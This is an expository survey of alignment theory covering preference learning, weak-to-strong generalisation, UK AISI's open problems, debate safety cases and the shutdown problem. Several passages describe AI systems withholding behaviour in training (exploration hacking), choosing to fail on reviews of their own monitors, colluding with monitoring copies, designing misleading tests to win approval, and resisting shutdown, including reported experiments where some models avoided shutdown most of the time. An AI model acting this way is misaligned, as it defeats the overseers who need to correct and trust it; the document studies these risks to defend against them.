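All of this assumes that people choose as if they had a score for each option. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study what the fitted scores mean when this assumption fails. The formula can represent a set of preferences only if the odds multiply. For example, if raters prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one, or about 86 percent of the time.

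Suppose they prefer A to C only 55 percent of the time, perhaps because the two answers are good in different ways. No scores can produce these numbers, but the fitting procedure still returns some. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it returns the closest match the formula allows, where each pair counts in proportion to how often raters compared it. The choice of pairs therefore affects the result:

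| Pair | Raters' preference | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, 90% of comparisons involve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 55% | 41% |
| B over C | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| A over C | 55% | 67% | 61% |

In the last column the model ranks B above A, although two thirds of raters prefer A to B and A also wins against C. More data would not help, because the fit converges to these values with unlimited comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for raters who overlook some of what matters. When their preferences are all close to even, the fit can rank a worse answer above the best one even though the majority is right in every comparison.

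Pukdee and colleagues show that developers can make the formula fit exactly by always taking the winning answer from one source, such as a strong model, and the losing answer, independently, from another, such as a weak model. An answer that the strong model gives 20 times as often as the weak one then has a score of ln 20, or about 3. That score measures how typical the answer is of the strong model, which is useful only if the strong model's answers are better. The researchers also find that the number of comparisons needed depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the answers.

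### Raters who differ

Preferences can also fail to fit a single reward model when they come from different people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Their main theorem is that if all pairs of answers are compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each candidate earns a point for every rival it beats on each ballot.

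In the equal-pairs column of the table above, A's predicted wins add up to 55 + 67 = 122, and its actual wins to 67 + 55 = 122. The predicted and actual totals also match for B (108) and C (70). The best fit always matches these totals, so only an answer's average rate of winning affects its rank.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups of people, who value the answers as follows:

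| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of winning against the three answers, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. A beats each rival 60 percent of the time. B loses to A but beats C 90 percent of the time, so B has the highest Borda count. The chatbot would learn to give B, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B and A's average value is more than twice B's.

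If raters had never seen C, A would have won by 60 to 40. Raters could also manipulate the result. If 11 of every 100, all from the largest group, falsely said they preferred C to B, B's count would fall below A's and the group would get the answer it wanted. Voting theorists have studied both weaknesses, and the next section covers what they require of a good rule.

In this example the reward model goes against the majority's preference, but a reward model can also favour the majority when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, and suppose that 80 percent of its users come from high-income families. Most users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. The assistant therefore learns to leave it out, even for the students who need the money.

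No algorithm can always tell from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average value. Suppose everyone gives answer A the value 0, while half of the people give B the value 3 and the other half give it −1. B is then better on average. If the values for B are 1 and −3 instead, B is worse on average. In both cases exactly half of the people choose B, so the data are identical. However, if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across answers, the ranking fitted to the comparisons agrees with the ranking by average value.

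Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so developers can at least see where people disagree. They tested it on comparisons that raters had made for two purposes, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply to a manipulative prompt (a jailbreak) above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves did this 25 percent of the time. When they used the low end of each range as the score, one version of their method reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

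The researchers deliberately strengthened the hidden context. In the original data, a model could tell from the prompt which purpose applied, so they had another AI model relabel a random half of the comparisons for the opposite purpose. They tested only which reply the reward model preferred and did not train a chatbot with it.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Future raters will also have to judge work that the AI system understands better than they do. In 2023 OpenAI researchers imitated this situation by training GPT-4 only on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. On many tasks GPT-4 then did better than GPT-2, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. It still did worse than when it trained on correct labels.

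Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when this must happen. Their theorem concerns predictions of a number, with the average squared difference as the measure of error:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels after training.

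Suppose a teacher marks four copies of the same essay without noticing that they are identical. The right mark is 10, and the teacher gives 11, 9, 12 and 12, so the teacher's mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The student recognises that the essays are the same, so it can only give them all one mark, and the mark with the smallest mean squared distance from the teacher's marks is 11. That distance, the student's misfit, is (0 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. The student's own error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

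The student improves on the teacher because it cannot reproduce the teacher's inconsistency. It does reproduce the consistent part of the teacher's error, which is one mark too many. If the teacher had given 11 to every copy, the student would have matched those marks exactly, with no misfit and no gain. This is a problem for oversight because people make systematic mistakes, and a capable model may learn to predict them. ARC's human simulator, the reporter that outputs what a person watching the video would believe, is an example of such a model.

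The theorem assumes nothing about the teacher, but it needs three things from the student. The correct rule must be among those the student can learn. The student must find the learnable rule that best fits the teacher's labels. The set of learnable rules must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable rules is learnable. The set is convex if training adjusts only the last layer of a network. Without convexity, the student can do worse than the teacher. Suppose the correct mark for every copy is 10, the teacher always gives 12, and the student can only give 10 or 13. The student chooses 13 because it is closer to 12, so its squared error is 9 while the teacher's is 4.

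A second theorem relaxes the first two conditions but gives a weaker bound. If the best learnable rule has an error of ε, the bound has an extra term on the order of √ε, so an unavoidable error of 0.01 can add about 0.1. Another term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. These terms can be larger than the predicted gain. Even so, the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on artificial and real data.

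Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification, which covers most language model training. When the set of rules is not convex, they let the student average k models, which adds to the bound an error term that vanishes as k grows.

Developers can measure the misfit without any correct labels, which makes the theorem attractive for oversight. However, they cannot check without such labels whether the student can learn the correct rule. If it can't, some of the misfit may come from the student's own mistakes.

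### The questions for learning theorists

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* page, published in August 2025, groups its questions under eight headings, from training dynamics to agent foundations. It covers one of the eleven research areas in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*. Many entries are closer to research programmes than to single problems. One concerns which choices of architecture and training method favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and another concerns the role of random noise in training. A third is to formalise the suggestion that when debaters must obey more consistency rules, the space of false arguments shrinks faster than the space of true ones.

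Several of the more mathematical entries come from Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which also has a prize attached. *Theory*, part of an online survey of AI safety research, describes the agenda's aim as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for two of them to be aligned. Theorists would use this definition to state what a training method has to achieve.

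The entry on hidden rewards comes closest to a theorem. The world has a state S that the agent never sees directly, and a true reward R* depends on that state. The agent receives observations, chooses actions and occasionally gets a label, such as a comparison. UK AISI asks three things:

- Under what conditions do the data determine R*?
- If they do, how many samples does the agent need to learn R* to a given accuracy?
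- If they don't, can the agent find lower and upper limits for R* that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions?

ARC's diamond fits this model, since R* depends on the diamond and the agent sees only the camera feed. If the labels depend only on observations and actions, and two states look the same whatever the agent does, no amount of data can show that one of them is worse. The difficult cases are those where some action would reveal the difference but would take a lot of resources or be risky. A theorist would still have to choose how the labels depend on what the rater sees, and how to measure accuracy.

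Another question is which prior a learner should use, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it has any data. Solomonoff's model of induction, which MIRI's 2014 agenda started from, favours simple worlds, but no computer can calculate it exactly. UK AISI asks for a prior that also favours simple worlds but lets a learner compute the best plan, and its expected regret, in time polynomial in the length of the world's description. Kosoy has proposed candidates, including one based on "string machines". The success condition is clear except for the word "simple", so a theorist could meet it with a very restricted set of worlds.

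The question about traps, or irreversible mistakes, is harder to state precisely. UK AISI asks for an algorithm with sublinear regret even when there are traps and the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. It suggests password-guessing games as a test. Suppose a door opens with one of 10,000 codes and locks forever after a wrong one. An agent that knows the code earns a reward every day, while a learner that doesn't know it will almost certainly earn nothing if it guesses and certainly nothing if it never tries. The learner's expected regret relative to the informed agent therefore grows linearly with the number of days. A positive result needs a weaker benchmark, and choosing a sensible one is part of the problem.

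Kosoy's work on ambiguous online learning starts from the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner for a class of rules. If the accountant flags every invoice above a secret limit, and there are 1,024 possible limits, the adversary can force at most ten mistakes, by choosing invoices that halve the remaining possibilities each time. If the limit can be any real number, the adversary can force unlimited mistakes, although randomly chosen invoices would teach the rule quickly. In the ambiguous version, the learner may name several possible labels instead of one. UK AISI asks whether this idea extends to deep networks, which requires a definition, and whether the resulting number predicts resistance to jailbreaks better than the original one, which requires an experiment.

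The entry furthest from a theorem relies on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of agents that use sets of probability distributions and plan for the worst one, because possibly none of their exact hypotheses is true. UK AISI asks whether one of its proposed laws could detect when two parts of a single network have begun to treat each other as agents with private goals. Nobody has defined what it would mean for parts of a trained network to do this.

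### Training that never reaches the equilibrium

Theorems about debate show that honesty wins when both sides play well enough, but not that training produces such players. UK AISI's alignment team writes in its research agenda that theorists need some reason to believe that a training run that has stopped improving has reached an equilibrium of the game. Learning theory can guarantee near-optimal results, but the team notes that this requires everything to be convex. On a convex problem, a learner that cannot improve by small steps has found the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the network can get stuck where every small change makes it worse but a large one would make it much better.

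In games, learning may also fail to reach an equilibrium. In the example of the auditor and the ten folders, the person hiding the receipt moves it whenever the auditor learns his habit, and she changes her search whenever he moves it. They can continue this way indefinitely without either settling on the equilibrium strategy of choosing a folder at random.

A third obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model in training withholds its best behaviour so that the behaviour is never rewarded and reinforced. This works because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. Suppose a debater could expose a certain kind of lie but does so only once in a million debates. In a run of 100,000 debates, there is about a 90 percent chance that it never does so. Its reward then stays level, and training looks finished to the developers. The reward curve would look the same if the debater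 had not discovered how to expose the lie.

UK AISI proposes some ways to look for the difference. Developers could sample many answers from a model they trust and measure how much better the best one is, to estimate the gain from more exploration. They could also freeze one debater and train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence it was not holding back. This second test works only if the other debater explores properly, which is uncertain in self-play because it may be a copy of the same model.

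The team looks to singular learning theory for a theoretical answer. This theory studies models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The UK AISI list includes the questions of whether learning theory can be used to detect that a model is stuck at a local optimum, and what learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. The second question is clearly posed, but any answer depends on a model of the network and its training, which the theorist must choose.

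### Errors in the worst places

Even if training works, learning theory usually guarantees only a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is small but not zero. The proofs treat failures as randomly distributed over the model's inputs. UK AISI points out that, in the worst case for safety, the model can choose which inputs it fails on.

Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 requests, one of which is to review a change to the software that monitors it. With an error rate of ε = 0.1 percent, it may fail on ten of them. If the failures are random, the chance that it mishandles the review is one in a thousand. If the agent chooses where to fail, it can always mishandle the review and still fail on nine other requests. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the average cannot distinguish them.

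Continued training during use doesn't close this gap. It reduces errors caused by differences between real requests and those in training, but it again guarantees only average performance over many requests, and in some settings a single error is enough to cause great harm. UK AISI mentions the simple precaution of combining a large number of outputs so that no single one has any effect. If a model errs at random on one answer in ten, a majority of three independent answers is wrong less than 3 percent of the time, but if it deliberately answers a particular question wrongly, all three answers are wrong.

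A better defence would prevent the model from recognising the important cases. Goldwasser and colleagues' method for cancelling backdoors does this by replacing each question with random-looking ones, but it works only for tasks with a known mathematical structure. UK AISI asks for other approaches:

- methods that keep the error rate at ε during use as well as in training
- limits on what a system is able to do in the cases where it fails
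- training-style checks on actions that the system is considering, before it carries one out
- protocols that let a system decline unsafe or uncertain questions, with a proof that the overseer still learns enough and that the cost to users stays bounded

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, wrote in a comment under UK AISI's agenda that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the whole problem than he had thought. He found this encouraging because it might be tractable, and he saw an opening for learning theory about the errors that remain.

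## 2023 to 2026: questions for game theorists and economists

Economists have long studied how one person, the principal, can get another, the agent, to do a job the way she wants, usually through a contract that fixes the agent's pay for each outcome. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued that a reward function plays the same role for an AI system and falls short for the same reasons. Nobody foresees every situation, and writing more terms takes time. A court can't enforce terms it can't verify, just as developers can't train a system on a goal they can't measure. They conclude that faulty reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

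Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. It knocks over a vase in its path because its reward function doesn't include vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention it either. She expects that breaking it would cost her money or damage her reputation, so law and custom fill the gap in her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligned AI systems will also need to predict what a community would condemn. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes held medical equipment that injured people urgently needed.

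They also draw on a theorem by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks. Tying pay closely to a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others, so a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to base their pay on test scores. Likewise, a self-driving car may drive better with a weaker reward for speed if its developers have no reliable way to reward courtesy.

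### Combining the preferences of many people

The contract for the boxes has one principal, but developers train a chatbot on the judgements of many people. After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) published *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They invited social choice theorists, who study voting and other collective decisions, to work on who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it.

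Some old problems from voting theory matter more for chatbots than for elections. One is that adding a near-copy of an option, called a clone, can change the winner. If 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent of first choices. Chatbots often produce nearly identical answers, and Conitzer and colleagues note that the Borda count, the voting rule that standard reward learning implicitly follows, also handles clones badly.

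Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward learning against two basic requirements:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one answer to another, so does the reward model.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that the reward model can express, the model adopts that ranking.

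Every standard voting rule meets the first requirement. In their model, both the raters and the reward model score an answer by a weighted sum of its known features. They prove that fitting such a reward model by minimising any of a wide class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both requirements.

Their counterexample has six answers, which Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, cut to four. Here is a version with two features, where raters compare every pair equally often:

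| Answer | Words | Clarity (out of 100) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 90 | 1.045 |
| B | 198 | 91 | 0.550 |
| C | 200 | 90 | 0.558 |
| D | 100 | 40 | 0 |

Two of the three raters like both detail and clarity, and would give up six words for one more point of clarity. They rank the answers A, B, C, D. The third wants the shortest answer and ranks them D, B, C, A. All three prefer B to C, but the reward model scores C above B.

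The model has only two weights, and the large differences between answers determine them. Raters prefer A to C and C to D by two to one, and the model fits both preferences mostly by rewarding length. B and C are so similar that the unanimous vote for B hardly affects the fit, and the model ranks B below C because B is two words shorter. The model also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking of A, B, C, D, which other weights would have produced.

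The gap between B and C is tiny, and a chatbot trained on these rewards would favor A anyway. The theorem shows that such failures can happen, but not that they are common or large. The weights that the published proof gives for the majority put two answers in the wrong order. A larger second weight fixes this error, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) also reports that the proof is correctable.

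One proposed repair is to penalise the model only for disagreeing with majorities. This meets the second requirement, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule that depends only on majorities can meet the first. They propose a rule that meets both. It starts with the answers that some set of weights can put first without overriding a unanimous preference, and gives first place to whichever of them wins the most head-to-head majority votes. It then fills the other places in the same way.

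Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a more flexible reward model can still go against unanimous preferences, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a network with one hidden layer of fixed width. Changing the data works better. If comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two answers in each pair are always equally far apart, a linear model respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, though it can still go against the majority.

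Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum and look for the smallest total deviation that satisfies both requirements. These deviations don't help with answers that nobody has compared, so the researchers also choose weights for which the weighted sum alone violates few requirements. On a real dataset, this reduced violations by about 16 percent compared with the ordinary linear fit.

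All these rules assume that raters have preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up answers on the spot, especially about values. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### Raters who misreport

Raters with firm preferences may have reasons to hide them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6 average 5. If the first person reports 0, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. The median is 6 either way.

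Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who each want the finished chatbot to suit them. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They use a small example to show that an existing method, which maximises the raters' total value, is not strategyproof. Suppose one answer has half a unit each of humour and detail, and another has three quarters of a unit of humour and no detail. The first rater values only humour and the second only detail. If both are honest, the method picks the first answer, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If the first rater claims to dislike detail as much as she likes humour, the two reports on detail cancel out and the method picks the second answer, which is worth 0.75 to her and nothing to him.

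Making the method strategyproof reduces its accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof relies on a 1970s theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. For instance, if the method follows one of ten raters, he may slightly prefer an answer worth 1 to him and nothing to the others over an answer worth almost 1 to everyone. The average value is then 0.1 instead of almost 1.

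To avoid this, they restrict the problem. If developers can adjust each feature of the chatbot's answers independently, a median works much as it does for ratings. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the chatbot that does best under a pessimistic reading of the remaining uncertainty. With d features and n comparisons per rater, a liar's gain is at most on the order of √(d/n). The loss in average value is at most on the order of

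√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term shrinks only as the number of raters grows. With 100 raters, offsetting the factor k in the second term takes 10,000 times as many comparisons from each rater. The bound also relies on the median rater being close to the average one. In the Pell Grant example, most students would slightly rather not read about a grant that a few badly need, so the median reflects the majority's preference.

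Exaggeration is another problem when choices are noisy. A rater who picks an answer more often appears, under the Bradley-Terry formula, to prefer it more strongly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves for one model of RLHF that a rater always gains by exaggerating, and that her gain increases with the amount of exaggeration.

Payments are another remedy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that make honest reports worthwhile even when nobody can check the truth directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as an open question how to choose incentives, sampling and aggregation rules that withstand manipulation.

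### The shutdown problem

An AI system can also have reasons to resist the people who direct it. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, it pursues its goals competently.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out Thornley's theorem and disputes what others infer from it. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences are transitive and do not depend on what else is on offer. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it doesn't mind swapping equally good results within a gamble. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterward.

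An agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing, and one that expects to do worse will press it. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. There is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can reduce this to 10 percent. Its expected score is 5 points if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it interferes, so it interferes. It would interfere even if that raised its expected score by only a hundredth of a point.

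An agent that was indifferent between running and shutting down would have no motive to interfere with its shutdown, but an agent that wants points cannot always be indifferent. If it were indifferent between a short life with one point and a long life with two, and between the same short life and a long life with three, it would have to be indifferent between two points and three.

Thornley therefore proposes incomplete preferences. For example, someone may be unable to rank two careers even after the salary in one rises slightly. If she had been indifferent between them, she would now prefer the one with the higher salary. Thornley's agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers a five-step life with more points to one with fewer, but doesn't rank a five-step life against a two-step life. The theorem then doesn't imply that the agent has a reason to interfere with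 the button.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way on grids where they collect coins. The agents learned to choose each run length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that this wastes coins. Suppose a run lasts two steps, enough for one coin, but pressing a button extends it to five steps, enough for two. An ordinary agent always extends the run. The trained agent does so half of the time, so it averages 1.5 coins, and if the long run offered 100 coins, it would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run for equally long. The agent also delays its shutdown half of the time when it gives up nothing by doing so, so random choice alone doesn't satisfy the second condition.

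Thorstad also questions whether the theorem applies to the case people worry about, in which somebody has asked the agent to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about the harm may want to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes would also mind ignoring the request, and that preference violates the sixth assumption. Thornley replies that developers cannot reliably train an agent to do everything they want, or to dislike tampering with buttons. Thorstad accepts the first point but thinks imperfect obedience falls far short of risking a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

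That disagreement is about what training produces, which the theorem does not cover. Thorstad cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The task was harmless, and in a follow-up by another team the models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. For both sides, these results are weak evidence of how models would behave in dangerous situations.

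*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an AI system that tries to satisfy the preferences of a person whose message to it includes an instruction to shut down or keep running.

### UK AISI's questions

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats the AI system as the strategic player. The page does not cover how to combine people's preferences or get honest ratings from them. UK AISI says it chose areas it thinks the field underrates, and there were already many papers on social choice by then.

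| Area | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Information design | When does debate fail if the debaters choose strategically what to reveal? What changes if a system knows that training may modify it? How can people learn from a system that is trying to deceive them? |
| Robust mechanism design | Which incentives still work if the system can do things nobody foresaw? Does a system that ignores the future seek less power, and how much less useful is it? |
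| Bounded rationality | Do other models of limited reasoning change the outcome of debate? What does "more capable" mean when AI systems supervise stronger ones? |
| Open-source game theory and collusion | How can people stop AI systems from colluding with their monitors? How independent must two systems be for one to check the other? |

On deception, UK AISI starts from a 2011 model of persuasion by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Suppose a supervisor thinks a program has a 30 percent chance of being safe and will approve it only if she comes to think the chance is at least 50 percent. The AI system that wrote the program also designs the test, which every safe program passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. So 60 percent of programs pass, and half of those are safe. The supervisor approves them all, even though she knows exactly how the test works. If she accepted only tests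 that no unsafe program can pass, she would approve 30 percent. UK AISI asks whether limiting what a system may send can improve what people learn from it.

A 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll is a starting point for the problem of unforeseen actions. Suppose a principal knows that her agent can produce output worth 100 at a cost to itself of 25, but the agent may have other options she doesn't know about. If she pays it half of its output, the known option leaves it with 25. It will choose another option only if that leaves it with at least as much, which requires an average output of at least 50. She therefore keeps at least 25 on average, and by Carroll's theorem no contract guarantees her more.

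This assumes that output cannot fall below zero. Suppose the agent can take a costless gamble that produces 120 half of the time and loses 10,000 otherwise, and the agent's pay cannot fall below zero. The agent earns 30 on average from the gamble, so it gambles. UK AISI asks which contract is best when such actions are possible, and cites no paper that has found one.

The bounded rationality question is also mostly open. The theorems on debate at most limit a debater's computing power, and they assume that an honest debater makes no mistakes within that limit. Real debaters and judges might make more mistakes as an argument grows longer, and that could change which side wins. The reading that UK AISI suggests on this question covers debate and proof systems but offers no alternative model of the debaters. On situational awareness, UK AISI cites one 2024 paper, which models a system's uncertainty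 about whether it is in training as imperfect recall.

Open-source game theory, which has a larger literature, studies players that can read each other's code. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where two ordinary players would betray each other, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching. The same strategy could let an AI system collude with a copy of itself that is supposed to monitor it. Andrew Critch and colleagues published a list of open problems on the subject in 2022, which UK AISI includes in its own list.

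For a wider set of problems, UK AISI refers readers to a 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. The taxonomy sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and conflict can arise even when every system does what its own user wants, as when two negotiating agents each hold out for a better deal and reach none. UK AISI's questions are mostly about whether one system serves the people who direct it. They overlap with the taxonomy mainly on collusion and on agents that hold private information.

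## 2025: the UK AI Security Institute derives a problem list from a safety case

UK AISI's alignment team wrote out an argument that a future AI system would be safe, marked the steps that nobody could yet support, and asked theorists to work on them. MIRI and ARC had instead listed problems that came up in their own research.

UK AISI's alignment team explained this method in its research agenda in May 2025. The team thought that researchers struggle to tell which alignment problems matter most because the value of one result depends on what others are doing. A theorem about an oversight method, for example, is of little use until someone finds an efficient way to run the method. Researchers therefore tend to pick problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect the rest. With an explicit argument for how the results would fit together, many people can work on different parts at once.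 The team planned to restate the gaps as problems in existing fields, then find and fund specialists who weren't yet working on alignment. It claimed that the argument made clear what a solution had to achieve and what it could assume, not that the problems were new.

### A safety case with blanks in it

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe where its owners plan to use it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. They consider the danger that the system sabotages this research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy of the system advises the developers but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive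 something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre.

The company trains the system with prover-estimator debate, a protocol that the team had not yet published. In it, a prover breaks an answer into subclaims and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability. To show that the system is safe, the developers have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, meaning that it has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
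2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit ε while the system is in use, because the developers keep training it on debates about its answers and actions.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The fourth claim rests on arithmetic. Suppose it takes ten bad actions to produce a false paper that nobody catches, and the system takes 1,000 actions per run. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it takes about one bad action per run. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as it could, so they don't need to know which errors are deliberate. The resets stop bad actions from adding up across runs, unless the system interferes with the resets or its copies coordinate without communicating. The argument fails where a single error could be a disaster. The team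 hoped that careful use of early, very capable systems for alignment research would not be such a case.

The second claim has to be supported indirectly, because people who could check the answers directly would not need debate. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks simulated human judges about each line of argument. M could not be run in practice, so the developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true even under small perturbations.

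The sketch is a diagram of claims, the evidence for them, and "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. Buhl and colleagues left a box blank where they had no evidence. They had none for stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities do not change the outcome, or for their hunch that exploration hacking is the main thing that could keep training from reaching the right equilibrium. They concluded that the argument as a whole "is not strong with current techniques".

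Most of the gaps reappear as questions on the longer list that UK AISI issued that summer:

| Claim | What the argument lacks | Question for theorists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system plays well | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can do so | Under what natural assumptions can the estimator run in polynomial time? |
| 1. The system plays well | Assurance that no debater holds back | Which protocol provably prevents exploration hacking? |
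| 2. Good play means few errors | A reason to expect stability | Can theorems that make unstable computations stable be extended to arguments in ordinary language? |
| 2. Good play means few errors | Judges without systematic errors | Can the estimator block questions that exploit human bias? |
| 2. Good play means few errors | A check that terms keep their meaning from one subclaim to another | Can cross-examination return without letting obfuscated arguments back in? |
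| 3. Errors stay rare in use | A way to foresee behaviour that training did not reach | In which models can one find the situations where a system would misbehave? |
| 4. Rare errors do little harm | Protection against correct answers that serve a hidden aim | How can one restrict a system's choice among equally good answers? |

### People who are wrong in the same way every time

The question about human bias shows how the method works. M relies on human judgement, or a model of it, at the end of every line of argument. Random mistakes average out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit a bias that the judges share. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. In mathematics, experimenters can compare people's judgements with known answers, but people who do well there may do worse on questions that nobody can check.

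Some evidence suggests that experiments have made oversight look easier than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols had seemed effective. It found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Within a week of the sketch, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) replaced the missing evidence with a weaker assumption. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a probability distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may then pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

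Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can rewrite 100 answers. If Alice's argument needs 50 particular answers all to be "yes", Bob changes one of them and wins. If she needs only a majority of 500 answers, and 400 of them are "yes", he can reduce the 400 to 300, which is still a majority, so she wins. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when her argument survives any set of errors of this size. This protects the judge from people's real errors if they fit within the limit. Bob could then correct all of them, so Alice can win only if her argument also works with the correct answers.

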